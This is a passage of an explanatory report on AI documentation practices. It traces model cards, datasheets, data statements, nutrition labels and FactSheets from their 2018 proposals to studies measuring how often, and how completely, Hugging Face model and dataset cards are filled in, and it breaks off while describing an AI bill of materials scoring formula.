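# Model cards, datasheets and AI nutrition labels: how widely they are used and how well they are filled in

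## What are model cards, datasheets and AI nutrition labels meant to do?

Model cards, datasheets and AI nutrition labels are standard documents about artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the data behind them. A model is the program that results when software learns patterns from examples. A model card is a short document that describes one model's intended use, training, test results and limits. A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset, which is a collection of examples used to train or test a model. An AI nutrition label puts similar information about a dataset, model or product on one page or in one graphic, like the label on packaged food. The makers of a model or dataset normally fill in these documents themselves, for readers who had no part in making it and have to decide whether to use it.

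Most of these forms date from 2018, when several groups of researchers at universities, Google, Microsoft and IBM proposed them within a few months of one another. The groups were all responding to the way developers used models and datasets built by strangers, often with little or no description, in hiring, medicine, lending and policing. Faults tended to be discovered only after someone affected had complained. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020; first draft March 2018) describes a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women ran as high as 33%, a gap that a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden from a buyer.

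### Documents about data

The food label is the most familiar pattern these researchers borrowed. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) copied even the typeface of the "Nutrition Facts" panel on American packaging, which the US Congress made compulsory for certain foods in 1990. Shoppers can quickly compare two cereals because both boxes list the same figures in the same order, next to a shared reference, the "Daily Value". Holland and colleagues wanted data specialists to be able to compare datasets in much the same way before choosing one.

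In surveys cited as evidence that nutrition labels work, more than 80% of American consumers said they looked at the panel when deciding what to buy or eat. Five years after the labelling law, about a third said they had stopped buying some food because of the label. These self-reports are weaker evidence than records of what shoppers bought, and shoppers also said the Daily Value confused them. Datasets also differ from food in ways that weaken the analogy. Food manufacturers are legally required to print figures such as salt content, and there is an agreed way to measure them. There is no agreed list of what a dataset label should report, and in 2018 nobody was required to publish one.

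Holland and colleagues dealt with the missing list by building the label from seven modules that label makers can choose from. Only one is compulsory, and it gives basic facts about the file, such as its size, licence and share of missing entries. Two more hold written text on where the data came from and what each column means. Software generates most of the content of the other four: summary statistics, plots of one column against another, simulated data for thinly covered cases, and correlations with an outside reference such as the census. The team tried the design on a database of payments from drug and device companies to American doctors and hospitals. The census module showed a slight positive correlation between payments and the white share of a zip code's population, a pattern that a developer would want to know about before training a model on the data.

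In *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) redesigned the label after practitioners told them that a single static version could not be relevant to everyone using a dataset. Practitioners wanted to know about the problems that affected their own intended use. The new label is a web page with three panes. One pane gives an overview. In another, the reader picks an intended use and a type of prediction, and the page shows warnings for that combination, coloured by whether there is a known remedy. The last pane contains written answers about the dataset's composition, origin, collection and management, many of them to questions taken from datasheets. The new label also relies less on computed statistics and more on written description, though the team expected to bring some of the numbers back.

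*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) deals only with data for software that handles human language. Its approach comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers describe the people they studied so that a doctor can judge whether a result applies to a particular patient. A data statement covers why the texts were chosen, the variety of language, the speakers, the people who labelled the data, the situation in which the speech or writing took place, the genre and topic, and the quality of any recording. A long version goes with the dataset, and a summary of 60 to 100 words goes into every paper that uses it.

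One paper on data statements illustrates their purpose with an invented case. A hospital in the American Midwest builds a system that detects disease outbreaks from Twitter posts, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The system performs badly there, and for a long time nobody can tell why. The component that sorts posts by language had been trained only on edited American and British English, so it was discarding most of the Nigerian posts as "not English". The staff in Abuja could have seen the mismatch before installing the system if the component had come with a data statement describing its training data.

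Datasheets cover datasets of every kind. Gebru and colleagues took the name and the idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Two capacitors that are identical in theory can behave differently in a real circuit, and the engineer needs to know how before soldering one in. Here too the borrowed pattern has support that AI lacked: an international body with close to 20,000 contributing experts sets the standards and tests on which component makers rely. The questions in a datasheet fall into seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset:

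- Motivation: why the makers built the dataset, on whose behalf and with whose money. The aim is to get them to state their reasons and to bring funding interests into the open.
- Composition: what each item represents, how many there are, what is missing or wrong, and whether the data include sensitive or identifiable information about people. Users need this to judge whether the dataset suits their task.
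- Collection process: how, when and by whom the data came in, what the collectors earned, and whether the people in the data knew and consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the makers did to the raw data. Some treatments rule out some uses. Text reduced to a bag of words, for instance, is no good for a task in which word order matters.
- Uses: what others have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it.
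- Distribution: who may have the dataset, under what licence and with what restrictions.
- Maintenance: who looks after the dataset, corrects its errors and tells users about changes.

Gebru and colleagues spent about a year refining their datasheet questions, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams were likely to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. They also reworded questions that people were likely to answer with just yes or no. On lawyers' advice, they replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones.

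### The model card and its smile detector

A model can be poorly understood even when the dataset it was trained on is well documented. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, therefore proposed a companion document of one to two pages for the model itself in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They presented the proposal at a conference in January 2019, and most later templates derive from its nine sections.

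| Section | What the author enters | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Telling versions apart; spotting conflicts of interest |
| Intended Use | Main uses and users; uses that are out of scope | A quick warning, like those on food and toys |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that could change performance, and which of these the makers tested | Bringing out any gap between what matters and what the makers measured |
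| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Justifying the choice of measure |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, why the makers chose them, how they prepared them | Letting others judge or repeat the test |
| Training Data | The same details where possible, otherwise at least the spread over groups | Hinting at biases the model may have learned |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor, and for factors in combination | Finding out for whom the model fails |
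| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks, possible harms, steps taken against them | Recording what the makers weighed |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Untested groups, further tests needed, advice to users | Anything that has no other place |

The section on quantitative analyses is central to the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group, or "disaggregated", because an average can hide poor results for a minority of users. Suppose that a program makes errors on 4% of the faces in a group of 900 people and on 14% of the faces in a group of 100. That is 36 errors plus 14, or 50 in 1,000, so the maker can truthfully advertise an error rate of 5%, although the rate for the smaller group is almost three times as high.

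Their worked example is a program that classifies faces in photographs as smiling or unsmiling. They tested it on pictures of celebrities, sorted by apparent age and gender, and reported four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the program labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as unsmiling. The false discovery rate is the share of faces the program labels as smiling that are actually unsmiling, and the false omission rate is the share of faces it labels as unsmiling that are actually smiling.

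Over the whole test set, all four rates were between 4% and 14%, but they were less even across groups. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so the program's "smiling" labels were less reliable for them. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the program missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the program might be suitable for picking out "fun moments" in a photo collection, where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, but that it was a doubtful choice for a varied public. They suggested that further training on pictures of older men might help.

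The trouble with older men appears only when age and gender are combined, and Mitchell and colleagues asked for such combinations to be reported routinely. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people were men in the factory, so the separate totals did not show that Black women were getting neither kind of job.

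The sample card, which the inventors of model cards wrote as a showpiece, also discloses gaps in testing. It lists skin type, camera and lighting as things that probably affect the program, then states that the makers tested only age and gender because the dataset had labels for nothing else. But its section on training data is only one line naming the dataset, and its section on ethics is only two sentences about celebrities.

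A second sample card covers a program that scores online comments for "toxicity", meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The program's first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues put both sets of results on the card to show that a card becomes outdated, since one written for the first version would mislead a user of the fifth.

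### From single models to whole services

Customers usually use AI models through an online service, which may combine several models from different suppliers, such as one that turns speech into text and another that translates it. In *FactSheets* (2018), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM proposed a document for the service as a whole. They argued that safe components can make up an unsafe system, and unsafe components a safe one, so separate model cards would not establish whether the service is safe.

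FactSheets are modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport. In it, a manufacturer gives written assurance, with evidence, that a product meets a standard. The supplier runs the tests, and no outside laboratory is required. A FactSheet for an AI service has five categories: purpose, basic performance, safety (including fairness and how well people can understand the service's decisions), security, and lineage, the record of which data and versions went into the service. Suppliers may add test results later but may not delete any, and every change to the service requires a new version of the sheet.

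Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first. They expected suppliers to publish them because of peer pressure and because buyers would favour those who did, as with the Energy Star label on appliances. They recognised that suppliers who choose their own metrics and test conditions may choose flattering ones, so they proposed standardising the tests. They reserved outside certification for the highest-stakes cases, citing children's toys as a precedent.

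### What the authors promised and what they conceded

All of these proposals are meant to help readers make informed choices. Datasheets are also meant to make dataset creators reflect on their work. Gebru and colleagues ask creators to read every question before collecting any data, hoping that those who must explain how they obtained consent will think about it while they can still ask for it. For this reason, they insist that people, not software, write datasheets. Arnold and colleagues, by contrast, expected the tools used to build a service to supply most of a FactSheet's content along the way, because filling one in is laborious. Holland and colleagues likewise left several modules of their label to software. Automation may be the only way to get millions of documents written, but it doesn't make anyone reflect, whether or not the resulting documents help readers.

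The largest acknowledged limit of these documents is their reliance on honesty. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity, and they thought it unlikely that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits and hostile testing. Gebru and colleagues stated that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Chmielinski and colleagues warned that somebody might use a future version of their label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known faults.

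Documentation is also limited because makers cannot anticipate every use of a dataset, and because finding a bias often requires information about people's race, age or sex that the makers do not hold and perhaps should not. Bender and Friedman estimated that writing a data statement takes two to three hours once the facts have been gathered, and warned that gathering them could take much longer. Gebru and colleagues added that a truthful datasheet may create legal risk by revealing proprietary information, and predicted that teams would write datasheets only where the task fitted into their existing work.

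Each form also lets its author leave some information out. Makers of datasheets should omit questions that do not apply. Suppliers filling in a FactSheet may do the same, and may keep their algorithms secret. A model card may give only minimal information about the training data if the data are confidential. Each of these allowances is reasonable, but together they make an empty field hard to interpret. The question may not apply, or the author may not know the answer, may be withholding it, or may not have finished the form. Bender and Friedman advise stating when information is unavailable, which at least removes the doubt.

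Bender and Friedman also imagined, as a caution and not a forecast, what would happen if data statements became compulsory. In their scenario, the main professional body for language technology proposes a strict standard in 2026 and adopts it in 2028. Papers from under-represented regions decline in number because editors reject them for missing or inadequate statements. Fewer researchers build new datasets, since it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. Bender and Friedman recommended wide voluntary use before any standard.

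### Cards on Hugging Face, and system cards

Most model cards today are pages on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models and datasets. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models and datasets on such platforms at more than two million. Each model on Hugging Face has its own folder, and its card is a text file in that folder named README.md, which the site displays as the model's front page. Dataset cards, the site's equivalent of datasheets, work the same way.

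Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide for uploaders, describes a card as having two parts. The first is a block of metadata, short tags in a fixed format that give the language, licence, training datasets, task and any earlier model on which this one builds. The site uses the tags to sort search results and link related pages. The second part, below the tags, is free text for human readers. Many programming tools add tags automatically when someone uploads a model, so a card may contain information that nobody entered by hand.

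Hugging Face offers a template for the free text. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the model card paper, helped revise it in 2022. The template keeps most of the original headings and adds others, such as environmental impact. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among three roles: a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone skilled in analysing how technology and society affect each other, such as a lawyer or a sociologist. A hobbyist working alone presumably fills all three. The guide recommends breaking test results down by group, but acknowledges that people mostly use the section to report overall scores on standard tests, the practice that model cards were meant to change.

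Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, part of a course for developers, says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that developers may leave sections out. The company has instead made cards easier to produce, putting convenience well ahead of reflection. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* points to a button that fills a new card with placeholders from Hugging Face's template, and to an add-on that lets an AI coding agent upload a model and handle its card and tags.

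Large AI companies have instead moved to longer documents. A system card is the report that a company publishes with a new model or product, mainly about tests of what it can do and how safe it is. Zhang and colleagues describe system cards as the successors of model cards and data cards, and cite documents from OpenAI and Google as examples. The extra length makes sense because these documents have more to cover. The smile detector had one task and two possible answers, so two pages were enough to tabulate its errors. A chatbot that writes code, gives medical advice and searches the web has no such short list of errors, and its behaviour also depends on the filters and tools around the model, much as Arnold and colleagues had argued about services. But with the longer format, readers lose the quick comparison that made the food label attractive.

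### Existence, completeness, candour and use

Whether these documents have worked is really four questions, and an answer to one of them settles little about the rest.

On Hugging Face, a model card can be just the unfilled template, with the words "More Information Needed" after developer, model type, language and licence. A count of models with cards would still include it.

Completeness is how many of the template's fields the author has filled in, regardless of the quality of the text. A related measure, the fill rate, is the share of documents in which a particular field contains any text. A careless count would include fields that contain only "More Information Needed". *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) calculated fill rates for about 32,000 cards and found large differences between sections.

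A candid document states the weaknesses its makers know of and reports their results accurately. Mitchell and colleagues could have filled in all nine sections of the smile detector's card but reported only the overall error rates, leaving out the results for older men. The card would have been complete but misleading. Software can count thousands of filled fields, but to catch an omission like that, someone has to test the model again or find another record of how it performed.

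The founding papers expressed hope that people would use these documents, but offered little evidence that they would. None reported a trial in which people chose better models or datasets with the document than without it, and Bender and Friedman wrote that nobody could test the benefits of data statements until the practice had spread. Holland and colleagues cited research on privacy policies in which readers given a nutrition-style label found information faster and more accurately than readers given other formats. That finding doesn't show that people would reject a dataset because of what they read on its label.

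## How many models and datasets on public repositories are documented, and what is left out?

About two in three models on Hugging Face now have a model card, up from roughly two in five in 2022. The site has grown so quickly that the number of models without a card has risen too, from about 43,000 to more than a million.

### Counting the cards

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) made the most recent count for *Studying AI Act Mentions*, a study of how often people on Hugging Face refer to the European Union's AI law. They collected the public repositories that users had created there up to 2 September 2026 and found a card for 66.4% of the 3,030,698 models and 71.1% of the 1,028,533 datasets. They checked only whether a README.md file existed, so an untouched template counts as a card. The figures may be slightly low because some owners deleted their repositories or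 closed them to the public during the three weeks of collection.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also counted Spaces, small applications that people can try in a browser on the site. Of these, 99.5% had a card, because a Space needs the settings in its card to run.

The most detailed counts are older, from when the site was much smaller. Liang and colleagues, two of whom worked at Hugging Face, listed all 74,970 model repositories on 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111. The text of their preprint gives the share as 44.2%, but the counts work out to 42.8%, the figure also given under one of their charts. The cards came from 6,392 of the site's 20,455 uploaders, so more than two thirds of uploaders had published none.

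A few months earlier, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, had collected the cards of every model and dataset on the site. Excluding empty cards, 39.6% of models and 28.5% of datasets had one. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, counted dataset cards in March 2023 and reported the share of datasets with a card, both including and excluding empty files.

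| Count | Date of data | Items | Share with a card file | Share with a card that contains text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 55,280 models | | 39.6% |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 6,758 datasets | | 28.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 models | 42.8% | |
| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 24,065 datasets | 58.2% | 30.9% |
| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | September 2026 | 3,030,698 models | 66.4% | |
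| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | September 2026 | 1,028,533 datasets | 71.1% | |

The shares for datasets differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Nearly half of the card files that Yang and colleagues found were empty. Excluding those lowers their share from 58.2% to 30.9%, close to the 28.5% that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found after also removing empty cards. The 71.1% for 2026 is comparable to the 58.2% because neither figure excludes empty files, and it is unknown how many of those 731,000 dataset cards contain any text. For models, three months of new uploads and a few empty files could explain the small gap between 39.6% and 42.8%.

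All of these counts give an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of people use. But most downloads were of documented models and datasets. The 42.8% of models with a card accounted for 90.5% of all model downloads in 2022, and the 30.9% of datasets with a non-empty card accounted for 95.0% of dataset downloads in 2023. Only 82 datasets made up 80% of all dataset downloads.

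### What model cards leave out

Liang and colleagues also measured how complete the cards were. They used software to search the headings and text of all 32,111 cards for keywords that suggest a particular section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. The table gives the share of cards in which the software found each section, both for all cards and for those of the 100 most downloaded models.

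| Section | All cards | Top 100 by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental Impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These percentages are shares of cards, and most models had no card. Only about 7% of all 74,970 models had a section on limitations. Documentation also improved less with popularity than the right-hand column suggests, because much of the improvement was among the few most popular models. Among the 1,000 most downloaded models, 22.1% of cards had a Limitations section, not far above the figure for all cards.

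Many cards have a Training section, but most of these sections don't describe the training data. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in them by topic and found that 39.5% of the sections gave settings such as the number of training rounds, while only 32.7% described the data. About a quarter of all cards therefore describe the training data. The settings can help an engineer repeat the training, but readers can learn little from them about which people the model might fail.

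The differences between sections were growing. After adjusting for the type of model, Liang and colleagues estimated that the fill rate for Training rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while Limitations fell by almost 0.3 points and Evaluation and Citation fell more slowly. They took this as evidence that people were increasingly reluctant to discuss limitations, but their data don't show that attitudes changed. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, and many new hobbyists and software-written cards could have lowered the average without any author becoming more reluctant.

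Environmental Impact was the only other section that became more common, and software certainly explains why. Of the 639 cards with this section, 542 (84.8%) contained standard text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card. Only 97 of the 32,111 cards had an Environmental Impact section from another source. Liang and colleagues welcomed the tools for making developers more aware of emissions. The tools may do this, but a developer can publish the emissions figure without looking at it.

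Keyword searches on this scale inevitably make mistakes. Liang and colleagues reported that their method could assign 89.5% of sections to a category and took this as proof of its reliability, but the figure doesn't measure whether the categories were correct. It helps that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues used the slower method of reading a random sample of 378 model cards themselves, comparing each with the nine sections of the original proposal by Mitchell and colleagues.

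They found much the same imbalance. Basic details of the model appeared in 93.7% of the cards, and more than half had headings for training data and intended use. Metrics appeared in 6.9%. "Ethical Considerations" and "Caveats and Recommendations" each appeared in 0.3% (one card in 378). That is far below the 17.4% for "Limitations" in the larger study, probably in part because many Hugging Face cards use different headings from those in the original paper.

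Reading the cards by hand also revealed empty sections. In 31% of the cards, the heading for intended use had nothing under it, which leaves only about 21% with any text on the subject. Training data sections were blank almost as often. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues singled out a model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president, as one example of undocumented risk. Its card had no ethics section and no caveats, although a business using the model could run into legal trouble.

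Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, looked at three things a company would want to know before building a model into a product. They collected the tags of 159,132 models in February 2023. Only 14% had a tag naming a training dataset, and about 32% had a licence tag. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a later count in which 37.8% of models declared a licence in machine-readable form, a small improvement.

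Tags miss whatever the author wrote in the free text, so Pepe and colleagues also read 389 cards, taking the most downloaded models for each kind of task. Of these, 226 (58%) identified the training data in some way, though the paper's summary says 61%. Only 143 of the 226 had used the tag, so a count of tags alone would have missed the other 83. Even in this favourable sample, just 72 cards (18%) described any bias.

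The sample included 62 models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulated environment. None of their cards named a dataset or a bias, though questions about data and bias only partly apply to such models. Without these models, the share of cards naming a dataset rises to 69% and the share naming a bias rises to 22%, so the gap remains.

The cards that did describe bias could be very specific. One card, for a program that classifies sentences as positive or negative, gave results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by the name of a country. The program gave a probability of 0.89 that the sentence was positive for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. Anyone planning to use the program on reviews from around the world could easily see the problem from this example.

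More recent samples look better, though they are hard to compare with the older ones. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's internal design, computing requirements and performance measures. About 65% covered safety tests, and about 60% covered bias and out-of-scope uses. The lowest rate, around 20%, was for interpretability, meaning how well people can work out why the model produces a given output.

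Mamirov and colleagues conclude that rates for safety-critical topics often fall below 50%, but of the rates they give in the text, only the one for interpretability is that low. Their evidence on depth is stronger. Technical topics usually came with details, while safety, bias and limitations often got only a superficial mention.

Some of the rise since 2022 may be real, but a jump from 15.4% to over 90% for evaluation is too large to accept without question. Mamirov and colleagues describe their 100 cards as spanning many types and sizes of model, and do not say they chose them at random. A random card from the two million now on the site would probably be much emptier. The average score for model-card documentation was only 19.5% across the 97,940 models covered in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026).

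The 100 cards also had 947 different section names between them. Information on how to use the model came under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. This makes automatic counts less reliable, since software looking for a standard heading will miss sections with other names. It also defeats much of the purpose of a standard document, since someone comparing two models may have to read both cards in full.

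### What dataset documentation leaves out

Dataset cards, like model cards, are weak on social impact, biases and limitations. Hugging Face's dataset card template had five main sections, and Lang Oreamuno and colleagues checked 321 cards for content in each. Description, which covers what the dataset is, had at least some content in 68% of cards, and Structure, which covers how its files are laid out, had some in 67%. Dataset Creation had content in 17%, and Considerations for Using the Data, which covers social impact, biases and known limitations, in only 9%.

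The cards were especially likely to leave out information about people. Only 12% recorded who had labelled the data, and 18% recorded who had produced the source material. Bender and Friedman had wanted both facts in every data statement.

Yang and colleagues measured whether authors filled in each section and how much they wrote. In the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, Description and Structure made up about 70% of the text, and Considerations made up 2.1%. Authors who filled in Considerations evidently had things to report, since they wrote 98 words on average, but most of the others had not tried to fill it in.

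*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) compared Hugging Face with Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository, using 25 popular datasets from each. The preprint is dated 2025, but the study came out at a conference in 2023 and describes the repositories as they were before then.

Rondina and colleagues condensed the questions in *Datasheets for Datasets*, with some additions from other proposals, into short fields that a reader can mark quickly. A field scores 1 if the information is on the download page and 0 if it is not. A dataset's score is the average of the fields that apply to it, so a dataset with information for 12 of 30 applicable fields would score 0.4. A dataset of flower measurements would not lose points for lacking information about consent. Very few of the 100 datasets scored above 0.5.

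The scores for individual fields show where the gaps are.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the dataset | 95% |
| What each item in the dataset is | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When they collected the data | 19% |
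| Who paid for the dataset | 6% |
| Whether any of the data are confidential | 4% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |
| A list of known errors and corrections | 0% |

Thirty-eight of the datasets contained information about people, and the pages for two of them indicated whether those people had consented. None of the 100 pages included plots of one column against another, a probabilistic model of the data or correlations with an outside reference, all of which Holland and colleagues built into their 2018 nutrition label.

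A presence check doesn't show whether the information is correct, and Rondina and colleagues presented completeness as only the first thing to test. They also looked only at the download page, so facts given in an accompanying research paper instead count as missing. This is harsh on older academic datasets but reasonable for developers who go straight to the download button.

The design of each repository clearly affected what was documented, and for the fields described here, the choice of repository probably mattered more than how conscientious the datasets' makers were. All 50 datasets on Kaggle and OpenML had summary statistics, which those sites build into the page, while none of the 25 on Hugging Face did. Every dataset on OpenML and at UC Irvine had a licence, compared with 12 of the 25 on Hugging Face. All 25 Hugging Face datasets had information about updates, but none at OpenML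 or UC Irvine did.

A more recent and much larger sample suggests that the serious gaps remain. *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026) examined how ready popular datasets on Hugging Face were for regulation. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that only 3.5% of the 11,682 dataset cards described the source data, and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations.

### Why popular models and datasets have fuller cards

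Popularity is the best predictor of good documentation in nearly all of this research. Yang and colleagues found that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in all five sections of Hugging Face's template, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Their software accepted only the template's exact section titles, so it counted cards that covered the same topics in a different layout as incomplete, but that can hardly account for a gap of 78 points.

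The most recent comparison for models is *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It started with 2.67 million models in February 2026 and excluded any that were less than six months old, were smaller than 300 megabytes or had fewer than two likes. The likes requirement alone cut the number from 967,002 to 66,909. The study then compared the cards of the most downloaded 10% with those of the least downloaded 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular group. Popular cards also had more code examples and more links to research papers and GitHub.

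Wu and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a model was popular from 26 features. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Card length was the most useful feature, ahead of model size. The difference between popular and unpopular models may be larger across the whole site, because even the "unpopular" models in this study had more likes than over 90% of the models that met the other conditions.

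Wu and colleagues turn their findings into advice for developers, but they warn that the findings are not causal, so they don't show that a good card attracts users. A well-known company has the resources to write a long card, and its models would probably be popular even with a short one. Users also ask questions about popular models, which gives developers a reason to add explanations later. Another possible explanation is that many popular models came out of research projects that had already written up their work, since two thirds of the top 100 cards in 2022 included a citation, compared with 14.4% of all cards. Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 models in a small experiment, with mixed results.

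Even popular models often have incomplete cards. In 2022, 61 of the 100 most downloaded models with cards had no section on limitations, and 53 had none on evaluation. Many other products could depend on these models.

### Help with running a model, and reasons to reject it

Authors write most about how to run the model or load the data, and tend to omit anything that might persuade a reader to choose something else. Liang and colleagues sorted the text in the Uses sections of model cards by topic and found that 58.2% of the sections described what the model was for, 25.2% gave practical instructions, such as how to install it, and only 8.1% mentioned uses that were wrong or out of scope. For datasets, Rondina and colleagues report corresponding figures of 62% for recommended uses and 2% for uses to avoid.

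A third of the dataset cards that Yang and colleagues examined had a section with practical help on usage, although Hugging Face's template did not include one. Authors mostly ignored the template's prompts about biases and limitations.

The best cards are more balanced. Wu and colleagues read 18 cards for popular models. These cards were unusually long, with a median of more than 1,000 words. Seventeen included a block of code and 16 linked to GitHub. Twelve covered intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse, a much higher rate than in the older censuses, but the other six covered none of these.

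The gaps may be due as much to the work involved as to any wish to hide bad news. In 2022, the completion rate for How to Start, the section with instructions for running the model, was falling even faster than the rate for Limitations. Evaluation was among the sections least often filled in, even though good test results would help to promote a model. Testing a model properly and investigating its biases take time, whereas a training program can print out its own settings automatically.

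Authors may also be responding to what their users ask about. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussions about 38 much-discussed models on Hugging Face. Of these, 137 were about getting access to a model or understanding its licence, 121 about loading or deploying it, 72 about documentation and example code, and four about bias or content moderation. An author guided by these requests would add another code example before writing about bias. But people who post about a model have usually chosen it already, and those affected by its errors, such as patients or loan applicants, are unlikely to post there.

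## Does a filled-in field tell the reader anything?

A filled-in field often tells the reader nothing, but most methods of measuring completeness would still count it. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used software to turn 97,940 Hugging Face repositories into inventories with fixed fields. Almost every inventory contained a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text. The software probably caused some of this, so it matters how each method arrives at its figures.

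### Four ways of measuring completeness

Liang and colleagues calculated their fill rates with keyword searches, which are quick but miss sections with unexpected names and can count a heading with nothing under it as a filled-in section. A search for headings would have found a section on intended use in 52% of the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read, two and a half times the share that had any text in that section.

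People who read the cards themselves can avoid both mistakes, but reading is slow, so hand counts have covered only a few hundred items at a time. Readers also have to agree on what counts as an answer, such as whether "text from the web" describes a training dataset. If the only scores are 0 and 1 and they accept that phrase, it gets the same score as a full list of sources.

Scoring software copies information from each repository into a fixed set of fields, then counts the fields it has filled. It works well on tags and configuration files, which have a fixed format. It tends to miss facts written in ordinary prose, which makes scores too low. It may also inflate scores by filling gaps with standard text and counting those fields as filled.

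Language models can recognise a topic under any heading and grade how detailed the text is. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models this way. Their program searched the web for documentation on each topic, then three language models independently graded its detail, and the majority grade counted. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

A majority vote corrects an error made by one of the three models, but not an error they all make, such as mistaking fluent, general text for detail. If the search misses a document, all three will mark the topic absent. The total score also depends on each topic's weight. Mamirov and colleagues gave safety tests 25% of the total, critical risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks 20%, and energy use 1%. Someone mainly interested in climate or copyright would choose other weights and might rank the same models differently.

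*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) used a language model on a much larger scale, to sort the text of 123,013 model cards into standard fields. The language model gave each field a confidence score between 0.25 and 1, and these scores fed into an index of completeness. But a high score doesn't show that a field is informative, since a language model can identify a limitations section with full confidence even when the section contains only a warning that the model may make mistakes.

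Six annotators also prepared reference versions of 1,200 model and dataset cards. Their agreement was high, at 0.939 for model cards and 0.806 for dataset cards, where 1 is perfect. However, they could see the software's version of each card as they worked, so some of the agreement may come from starting with the same draft. Another program measured the agreement by comparing the meaning of their answers, and such programs can rate two sentences as similar even when only one contains "not".

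### How a card with no text can score 51 out of 100

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into an AI system, such as datasets, earlier models and software. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts of a product. Software companies already keep similar lists to find which products contain a faulty component.

Erfan and colleagues collected the records of 2,942,466 models and kept those with more than 100 downloads. They ran each one through a free generator from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The generator produces an inventory and a score out of 100, which OWASP says measures "how well the model is documented".

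The score has five categories. Required fields, metadata and basic information carry 20 points each, the model card carries 30, and links to outside sources carry 10. The calculation has two steps:

category score = (fields present ÷ total fields in the category) × category weight

final score = sum of the five category scores × penalty factor

The penalty factor is 1 when few fields are missing. The generator ranks some fields as critical and others as important. Two or three missing critical fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing important fields reduce it by 5%, and both reductions can apply to the same record.

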